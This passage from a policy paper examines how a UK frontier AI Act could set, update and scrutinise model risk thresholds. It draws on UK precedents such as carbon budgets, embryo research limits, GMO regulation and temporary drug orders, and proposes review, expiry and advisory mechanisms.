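Even if Parliament set the limit on AI risk itself, the Act would have to say whether the limit applied to each model or to all models together. Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch, and later replaced these with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000. This hardly changed the total permitted risk, but applying the new limit to each danger would have roughly tripled it. For AI, one forecast expects 81 models above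 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. If each carried an independent yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the combined yearly risk would be about 1 in 120.

Parliament could also specify how cautious the official must be, for example by allowing a model only if the highest credible estimate is within the limit. With evidence as poor as in this example, that rule might block almost every frontier model, while a rule based on the lowest estimate might allow almost all of them. Members may not want to choose either rule, but if the Act leaves the question open, whoever sets the threshold will have to decide it.

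Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, but not as their only basis, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. This is sensible, although it leaves officials more discretion. They also call regulators the most legitimate actors to define acceptable risk, a role that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee would give to ministers.

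### Delegation under deep uncertainty

Legislatures have delegated difficult decisions about carbon budgets, embryo research and genetically modified organisms when the science was far from settled. In 1990 nobody knew what embryo research would make possible or how modified crops would affect the countryside. On this argument, uncertainty is a reason to delegate, because an expert body can learn and correct itself while Parliament is busy with other bills.

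The argument is largely right about who should interpret the evidence. But Parliament kept important decisions for itself in all three cases.

Parliament itself set the main limit on embryo research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 forbids researchers to keep a human embryo beyond 14 days, or beyond the appearance of an early structure called the primitive streak if that comes sooner. A specialist authority licenses each project but cannot license one that breaks this limit. Parliament has let ministers extend the permitted uses of embryos through regulations that it votes on. In 2015, MPs voted 382 to 128 to allow a technique that uses a donor's egg to prevent some inherited diseases. In 2024 the authority proposed raising the limit to 28 days, which would require a new Act.

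The 14-day limit on embryo research is a better argument for putting the number in the Act than for delegating it. The disagreement was mainly about the moral status of an embryo, and everyone could measure 14 days. Until 2016, researchers could not keep embryos alive for nearly that long, so the limit hardly restricted their work for about 25 years. An AI threshold would come under pressure much sooner.

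The Environmental Protection Act 1990 and its regulations cover genetically modified organisms according to how people changed their genes, so nobody had to decide how dangerous an organism must be before the law applied. A developer who wants to plant a modified crop must assess the risks and obtain consent for that release, and ministers take advice from an expert committee. Crops normally move from sealed laboratories to small trials before wider planting. Parliament itself narrowed the rules in 2023 with an Act for England that eased the regulation of plants and animals whose genetic changes could also have come from traditional breeding.

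The European Union needed a threshold for labelling genetically modified food, because traces of modified crops get into other food by accident. The Commission proposed allowing 1% without a label, the European Parliament wanted 0.5%, and the 2003 law set the threshold at 0.9%. This was a political compromise, and politicians made it openly.

Case-by-case consent for genetically modified organisms suits an uncertain science, but Parliament does not vote on each decision. To copy this approach for AI, the law would need to define the models it covers by a feature as easy to recognise as genetic modification. Training compute comes closest, but a compute threshold goes out of date.

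Carbon budgets are the nearest precedent for having ministers set a number on expert advice. The *Climate Change Act 2008* requires the minister to take into account the advice of the Climate Change Committee, an independent expert body, and to get the approval of both Houses. The minister must also set each budget with a view to meeting the Act's 2050 target. According to the Canadian Institute for Climate Choices (2020), ministers may change that target only after significant developments in climate science or in international law or policy.

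The committee published its advice on the seventh budget in February 2025, which gave the government more than a year to study it, as ECIU's *Analysis* points out. On 2 June 2026 the government laid a draft order for 535 million tonnes, as the committee had advised, which is about 87% below 1990 emissions, according to Hansard's *Tuesday 2nd June 2026* (2026). The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee drew the order to the Lords' special attention because of its political or legal importance, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026 Work package* (2026). MPs approved the order on 24 June by 238 votes to 94, according to CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042*.

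In Hansard's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026), the minister calls the budget "science-led". But the government's announcement, *energy security jobs and investment boost through climate action*, also justifies the budget's level by saying it will benefit the economy and protect families from fuel price shocks. These are proper reasons for a minister to give, and MPs are well placed to judge them. Calling the level scientific makes it harder to see that the minister has made a choice.

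Parliament's control has been weaker than the Act suggests. A Delegated Legislation Committee dealt with the sixth carbon budget, which never had a full debate in the Commons, according to ECIU. Philip Dunne, who chaired the Commons Environmental Audit Committee, wrote that Parliament's role in approving budgets had been "widely criticised", including by the Prime Minister. Ministers can change even the 2050 target by order. In 2019 they did so on the Climate Change Committee's advice, replacing an 80% cut in emissions with net zero. MPs approved the change without a recorded vote after a debate of about 90 minutes.

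Still, members can compare each budget with the target. An AI Act would have no equivalent unless Parliament stated what risk it accepted. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which Birtwistle mentioned as a model for legislating before all the standards exist, does this in words. Ministers must write the safety principles for self-driving vehicles, but the Act requires them to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Parliament could set that benchmark without knowing how to test a self-driving car.

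A frontier AI Act could similarly prohibit models from giving a novice substantially more help with a biological weapon than search engines and textbooks did in a named year. Fixing the year would stop the baseline from rising with each new model. Experts would still disagree about whether a model met the benchmark, so the benchmark would not remove the choice described above. But members of parliament would have decided what the experts were trying to measure, and could question a minister whose threshold seemed too lax.

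### Evidence that the developer holds

Regulators in other fields also depend on companies for information, sometimes with terrible results. This has happened even in aviation, which has an agreed unit of measurement and decades of accident records. The American aviation authority let Boeing's employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and it did not fully understand a new flight-control system that contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

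British regulators would start from a weaker position with AI than with medicines. Computer Weekly reports that Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission cannot refuse or pre-approve new AI products. A drug company must give the medicines regulator enough evidence before it can sell a drug. An AI Act could require the same of AI developers, but this would help only if they knew how to produce the evidence.

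Developers don't have all the information either. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about malicious actors and society's vulnerabilities. A developer might find that its model gives useful advice on growing a pathogen without knowing that a terrorist group is trying to grow one, while the government knows about the group but not about the model. Somebody has to combine what each side knows, and a regulator with access to classified information is probably better placed to do that than a company.

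Companies also have an incentive to underestimate risk if a high estimate would block a release. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, such as getting the materials and releasing the weapon. If one team halved its estimate for each of five stages to help the company, then multiplied them together, the result would be 32 times too low. Separate assessors would make this less likely, though not if the same company chose and paid them all.

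Members of Parliament would be further still from the evidence, because they would see a minister's summary of a regulator's assessment, which might itself rest on tests the developer had run. Before voting on a threshold, they would need to know which estimates came from the developer and whether anyone had reproduced them.

### What a court can review

In the Wikimedia case, the High Court was reluctant to overturn imperfect thresholds, which is how judges typically treat technical numbers. A court can check the minister's powers, procedure and reasons, but it has no good way to decide that 10^25 FLOP is lawful and 3 × 10^25 is not.

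American courts have sometimes demanded more. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a limit on benzene, which causes leukaemia, in workplace air because the regulator had cut the limit from 10 parts per million to 1 without first finding that workers faced a significant risk at the old level. Under the leading opinion, the regulator did not need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions. Three years later, in a case about nuclear waste, the court said judges should be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. *Loper Bright* concerned the meaning of statutes, so it did not abolish that kind of deference.

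Under the benzene test, an AI regulator would have to explain why models above its threshold posed a significant risk. In the example above, it could cite the estimate of 1 in 100 and say that it had chosen to be cautious. A court might well accept that, but it might also accept a regulator's choice to rely on the estimate of 1 in 100,000. Judicial review would then stop a regulator from acting without reasons, but it would not settle how much risk the public should bear.

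A European case, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, deals with that question more directly. In 1998 the Council banned an antibiotic in animal feed because it might make bacteria resistant to human medicines, although the EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk. In 2002 the court upheld the ban. It held that public authorities could act before scientists had proved the danger, but not on a purely hypothetical risk, and that they had to give scientific reasons for departing from expert advice. It also held that the political institutions should decide how much risk was acceptable, because the scientific committee had neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibility. If an AI Act let an expert board set the threshold without a vote, a court that showed the same restraint would be deferring to people voters could not remove.

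## Keeping standards current without losing parliamentary control

Courts seldom correct technical thresholds, so an outdated one stays in force until somebody replaces it. Three recent rules about online services show how long it takes to make a technical rule: the UK's user thresholds for Category 1 services, an Australian standard on child sexual abuse and pro-terror material, and an EU delegated act on researchers' access to data held by large online platforms. The Australian standard also covers some platforms that deploy or distribute generative AI models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Online Safety Industry Standard 2024 under the Online Safety Act 2021*.

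| Stage | UK thresholds | Australian standard | EU delegated act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence and preparing a proposal | June 2023 to February 2024 (8½ months) | May to November 2023 (6 months) | April 2023 to October 2024 (18 months) |
| Settling the final text | February to December 2024 (9½ months) | November 2023 to June 2024 (7 months) | October 2024 to July 2025 (8 months) |
| Scrutiny and start | December 2024 to February 2025 (2½ months) | June to December 2024 (6 months) | July to October 2025 (4 months) |
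| Total | About 20½ months | About 19 months | About 30 months |

Parliament caused little of the British delay. According to UK Parliament, the department laid the draft regulations on 16 December 2024 and they took effect on 27 February 2025. Abolishing the votes would therefore have saved ten weeks, about an eighth of the total. Ofcom published the register that applied the thresholds 16 months later, on 10 July 2026 (Littlewood and Miah, 2026, *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services*).

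The Australian process took longer because the regulator chose to wait for parliamentary scrutiny. The disallowance period ended on 18 November 2024 and the standard came into force on 22 December, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *New world-first standards set new rules*.

A recent British revision was also slow, although revising an existing number should be quicker than making new rules like these. Investors must notify the government before they buy certain companies in sensitive fields, including AI, and regulations define those fields. The government began a 12-week consultation on new definitions on 22 July 2025. The minister, Jones (2026), in *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, announced the response nearly eight months later, on 12 March 2026. He decided, among other things, to change the AI definition so that it caught fewer low-risk deals, according to the UK government's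 *National Security and Investment Act Notifiable Acquisition Specification of Qualifying Entities Regulations*. The old definitions were to stay in force until new regulations went through Parliament later in the year.

A nine-month process for an AI threshold is therefore optimistic. It would allow three months for expert advice, three for consultation, one for drafting and two in Parliament. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it would grow about 4.8-fold in nine months and about 35-fold over the 20½ months of the British case.

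The four-month rate is uncertain. METR's original study in 2025 found that task length had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years, with signs of faster growth towards the end. During a nine-month process, task length would rise 2.4-fold if it doubled every seven months, and eightfold if it doubled every three. The measurements are also imprecise. METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol under its usual scoring ran from 5 to 40 hours, which is three doublings, or a year of progress at the four-month rate. Task length is not a measure of danger, so a threshold need not change at the same rate. Still, at any of these rates, the evidence behind a threshold will be out of date by the time it takes effect.

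### Orders that take effect before the vote

Under the made affirmative procedure, a minister can sign an instrument and bring it into force at once, but it lapses unless both Houses approve it within a fixed period. The government's chief legislative drafter told peers in 2021 that this was historically very unusual. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee records that before the pandemic she knew of it mainly in laws on civil emergencies and indirect taxes. Tax increases have to take effect at once because traders who hear of them in advance can buy before they start. An AI developer that learned of a lower threshold nine months ahead could similarly rush to release a model before it had to be tested.

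Parliament has no control for the first few weeks, and a later vote against the order does not undo what a regulator has already done under it. The committee also noticed a loophole that lets a minister keep substantial law in force without a vote, by letting an order lapse without a debate and then signing another. Under the negative procedure, by contrast, any member can at least table an objection and ask for an early debate.

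The usual objection is that urgent powers become routine, and their use during the Covid-19 pandemic supports this. Ministers used the procedure for many of the health restrictions. MPs first debated the spring 2020 lockdown regulations on 4 May, more than five weeks after they took effect. That September the government promised to hold votes before major national restrictions began, where it could. But on 24 December 2020 a minister signed new restrictions for England, which started two days later. The government laid them before Parliament on 29 December and both Houses approved them the next day, although the deadline for approval was 31 January. The two committees that examine instruments did not report until January. Parliament therefore voted too late on the spring regulations and without the committees' reports on the December ones. The Brexit Acts of 2018 and 2020 also let ministers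 use the procedure "by reason of urgency".

The Lords committee recommended an early debate, with the formal approval or a second debate later if the scrutiny committees raised concerns. An AI Act could require this. It could also forbid the minister to remake a lapsed order without a vote, and limit urgent orders to those that tighten a rule. Raising a threshold is never urgent in the same way, because a developer can wait a few months to be released from a duty.

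### Temporary class drug orders

Britain already does this for drugs. Chemists keep altering banned substances to make new ones that the law doesn't name, and evidence about their harm takes time to collect. Under section 2A of the *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971*, a minister can make a temporary class drug order, which bans the supply of a new drug for up to a year. The minister must first consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, an expert body, or have its recommendation. People must be misusing the drug or be likely to misuse it, and the misuse must at least be capable of causing harm. The order lapses after 40 days, not counting long recesses, unless both Houses approve it.

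The first temporary order in a decade took effect six weeks after the council's report. Orphines, a group of synthetic opioids, had contributed to at least 22 deaths when the council called for urgent action on 30 April 2026. Ordinary control needs approval by both Houses and an order from the Privy Council, which "can take a number of months", as the minister wrote in the Home Office's *Government response to the ACMD's seventh addendum on orphines* (2026). She therefore accepted the council's fallback recommendation of a temporary order. She signed it on 8 June and it took effect on 11 June, according to UK Parliament's *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Temporary Class Drug) Order 2026* (2026). If the length of task that AI models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow by only about 27% in six weeks.

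Parliament played a modest part. A Commons committee agreed to the order on 7 July, ten days before the approval deadline, with the opposition's support. But members asked useful questions, as Hansard's *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Temporary Class Drug) Order 2026* (2026) records. The order named seven chemicals, and a Conservative spokesman pointed out that an Australian monitoring network had identified 14 related ones. The minister agreed that new drugs appear as others are banned, and said the permanent law would use a broader definition. An urgent AI order that named particular models would likewise fail to cover related models it didn't name.

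The temporary order is also deliberately milder than full control. It makes supply and import crimes but not possession, which the Home Office's *Circular 002/2026* (2026) leaves to the permanent law. An urgent AI order could similarly require a developer to notify the regulator, secure the model and let AISI test it. Heavier duties, such as an expensive audit, would wait for ordinary regulations.

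The one-year limit on temporary drug orders has mostly worked. In 2014 a minister asked the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs whether orders should last two years. The council advised against the change in 2016, replying that it had finished its follow-up work on three earlier groups of drugs in time for permanent control within the year. For some stimulants related to methylphenidate (Ritalin), however, it asked for a second year because it lacked evidence on harm (*TCDOs and ACMD position on methylphenidate-based NPS*, 2016). The old order expired on 26 June 2016 and a new one started the next day (Hansard, 2016). Ministers also renewed an order on another stimulant, methiopropamine, for a second year to collect evidence (Hansard, 2017).

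The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs eventually recommended permanent control of both groups. It also thought the first ban might have led some users to switch to methiopropamine, according to its *ACMD annual report 2017 to 2019*. Developers could respond similarly to an urgent compute threshold by putting more effort into methods it doesn't count.

Ten years without a new temporary drug order suggest that an urgent power need not become routine if ministers must involve an expert body and the test for using the power is narrow. However, the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 also made temporary orders less necessary by introducing a general ban on supplying most psychoactive substances. AI has no such general ban, so ministers would probably use an equivalent power more often.

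The precedent has two weak points that an AI Act should correct. First, section 2A does not limit how many times a minister may renew an order, and each renewal takes effect before the vote. A problem that lasts into a second year is hardly an emergency, so both Houses should approve renewals in advance. Second, the existing Act lets a minister proceed against the council's advice after consulting it. New Zealand requires the minister to seek expert advice while the order is in force, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Temporary class drug orders*. It would be sensible for an AI Act to require advice at both stages, with a short opinion from AISI before the order and a full published assessment before any renewal.

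### Expiry dates and compulsory reviews

An expiry date, such as the two-year limit in the illustrative clause, makes a government return to Parliament, but it also gives power to anyone who can cause a delay. A developer that wants no threshold can get its way by keeping the replacement from passing before the deadline, without persuading a majority to abolish the threshold. In the United States, a law with an expiry date had allowed officials to inspect high-risk chemical plants for protection against terrorists. The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 in July 2023 to extend it, but one senator objected to a quick vote in the Senate and the law lapsed. More than a year later, Congress had still not restored it.

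The fallback threshold suggested for disallowance would also fill this kind of gap. The Act could also require the minister to lay a replacement three months before the deadline, and keep the old figure in force for another 60 days if the replacement has been laid but Parliament hasn't voted on it. Lobbying is harder to prevent. Developers will lobby whenever the threshold is open to change, but with a deadline their critics at least know when to do the same. If the fallback were stricter than the expiring rule, developers would have a reason to want the replacement passed on time.

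A compulsory review is gentler because the threshold stays in force whatever happens, but it can lead to no change. British ministers must normally put a review clause in regulations that affect businesses or explain why they haven't. Peter Kyle left one out for the Category 1 thresholds because a general review of the Online Safety Act would cover them between two and five years after the last of its main provisions came into force, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Online Safety Act 2023* (2025). The department also promised to keep the thresholds under review, but changing them requires more research by Ofcom. At the four-month doubling rate, even two years is enough for a 64-fold increase.

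An AI Act could set dates for reviewing the threshold, perhaps every six months, with no power to opt out. California's yearly recommendations come close to this, but its legislature need not respond to them. A stronger version would require the minister to lay a new threshold before Parliament or publish reasons for keeping the old one, and would give MPs a vote on those reasons. MPs could then reject a decision to keep the old threshold, which an ordinary veto over statutory instruments does not allow. Reviews twice a year would also take up officials' time, so each should cover a few published questions, such as which models just below the threshold AISI has found to be dangerous.

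### Thresholds that follow a formula

A formula can update a threshold without a new instrument. For example, the law might set a compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP and lower it by about 9% a month, which is equivalent to a threefold reduction each year. Developers could calculate the threshold for any future date, which makes this the most predictable of the remedies.

Income tax has a similar arrangement. British law raises the main tax-free allowance with inflation unless Parliament decides otherwise, and Parliament has frozen it since 2021. Inflation has an official index that nearly everyone accepts, but nobody publishes an equivalent for AI training efficiency, so the drafter has to guess how fast it will improve. The guess matters less over short periods, so a formula is a good way to cover the months between two votes but a poor substitute for the votes. After nine months, a formula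 that assumes threefold yearly gains would lower the threshold to 4.4 × 10^24, and one that assumes sixfold gains would lower it to 2.6 × 10^24. These results differ by a factor of 1.7, compared with eight after three years.

Formulas that depend on later measurements carry a bigger risk. If the threshold were always a tenth of the largest known training run, one company could raise it for everybody, at a time of its choosing, by doing a larger run. If the formula instead used an index that AISI calculated, AISI could change the law by changing its method. The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee considers such sub-delegation potentially worse for democratic accountability than delegation to a minister, and wants any such power to be limited and specific.

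When a formula sets the threshold, Parliament gradually loses control, because it votes once and the threshold then moves away from the figure members approved. Upper and lower limits on the threshold would help, as would having the formula expire after two years. Either House should also be able to suspend the formula by a simple vote, which would hold the threshold at that day's value so that one remains in force.

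### Decisions about single models

The quickest remedy is to let a regulator bring a single model within the law or delay its release. This can take only days and needs no statutory instrument. Britain has no general power of this kind. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs and peers in February 2026 that most British regulation assesses a product after release (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Woollacott, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, 2026).

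Parliament loses the most control when the regulator decides case by case, because it never sees a rule. A member of the public who thinks the regulator should have acted usually has nothing to challenge in court. Competitors may suspect favouritism, and fifty separate decisions could amount to a policy that nobody adopted. The Act could require the regulator to publish each decision with its reasons, and could make each decision expire after a few months unless the regulator renews it on fresh evidence. It could also require a general rule once the regulator has used the same ground, say, three times. The minister would then have to lay a threshold based on that ground before Parliament, and members could vote on the policy after seeing how it worked in practice.

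### Evidence that members cannot check

These votes give Parliament little control if members can't tell a good threshold from a bad one. Members need to know where the experts disagree, though they don't need to repeat the tests. An AI advisory body could publish the range of its members' estimates and name those who preferred another figure, as the Bank of England does when its committee votes on interest rates. An MP who learned that four of nine advisers wanted a threshold half as high would know what to ask the minister. Developers would quote the dissenters in court, but presenting a five-to-four split as unanimous would mislead Parliament about how firm the science is.

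Members also need advisers who work for them. Parliament has an office that writes briefings on science, but its staff do not audit the evidence behind individual instruments. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, is a better model. Its head is an officer of the House of Commons with a legal right to see departments' papers, and a Commons committee takes most of its questions from the office's reports. A small technical unit with a similar right could examine AISI's test results and report whether they supported the minister's figure. The unit would need protection from Parliament itself. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when a new majority stopped funding it.

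A permanent committee on the regulator would give the unit somebody to report to. The House of Lords set one up for financial services in 2024, after Parliament had given the financial regulators wider powers to make rules. In February 2025 this Financial Services Regulation Committee criticised the Financial Conduct Authority's plan to name more of the firms it was investigating, and the authority dropped the main part of the plan the following month. The committee had no veto and wasn't solely responsible, because banks, ministers and a Commons committee had objected too, but the case shows that sustained questioning can change a regulator's rule while it is still a draft. A committee that meets all year can also follow a dispute over scoring methods, which 17 MPs chosen for one afternoon cannot. The danger is that its members come to depend on the regulator and the larger developers for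 their understanding of the subject.

Some of the evidence will have to stay secret. A report explaining why a model fails a biological weapons test, for example, could help someone make a weapon. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee is a partial solution to this problem. Its nine members come from both Houses and see classified material, and Parliament appoints them from the Prime Minister's nominees. A similar group could read the full test results and tell the House whether the public summary was fair. Other members would have to trust the group, and the arrangement works badly if the government can edit its conclusions. An AI Act could let ministers remove dangerous details from the group's report but not its judgment on whether the summary was fair. Developers' trade secrets deserve less protection, because a company can profit from hiding a bad result.

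Advisers and committees cannot help keep standards current if British testers have no access to new models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. AISI said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. By 12 October AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A twice-yearly review that fell in September would have had to rely on older models or on the developers' own figures. The minister should have to tell Parliament when a review relies on either.

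### Training runs already under way

Developers can fairly object to frequent changes, since the threshold could move halfway through a training run planned months ahead. For precautions during training, the law could apply the threshold in force when the run began.

The protection for training runs already under way should not extend to release. If testers discover during a run that models of that size can break into hospital networks, the model should have to pass the newest test before customers get it. This may delay a launch after the developer has already paid for training. But the company that expects to profit from the model bears the loss, and it can plan for a delay by leaving time for tests. Exempting these models from the newest test would also encourage companies to start long runs just before each review.

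Fixed dates would make most changes easier to plan for. British governments have often started new business regulations on 6 April or 1 October for this reason, and an AI threshold could change on the same two days each year, with the draft published three months earlier. Urgent orders would still arrive without warning. If the minister used them only on expert advice and only for notification, security and testing requirements, a large developer could comply without abandoning a training run. A small company newly covered by the law because of an urgent order would find compliance harder, and the regulator would probably have to do the first round of tests for it.
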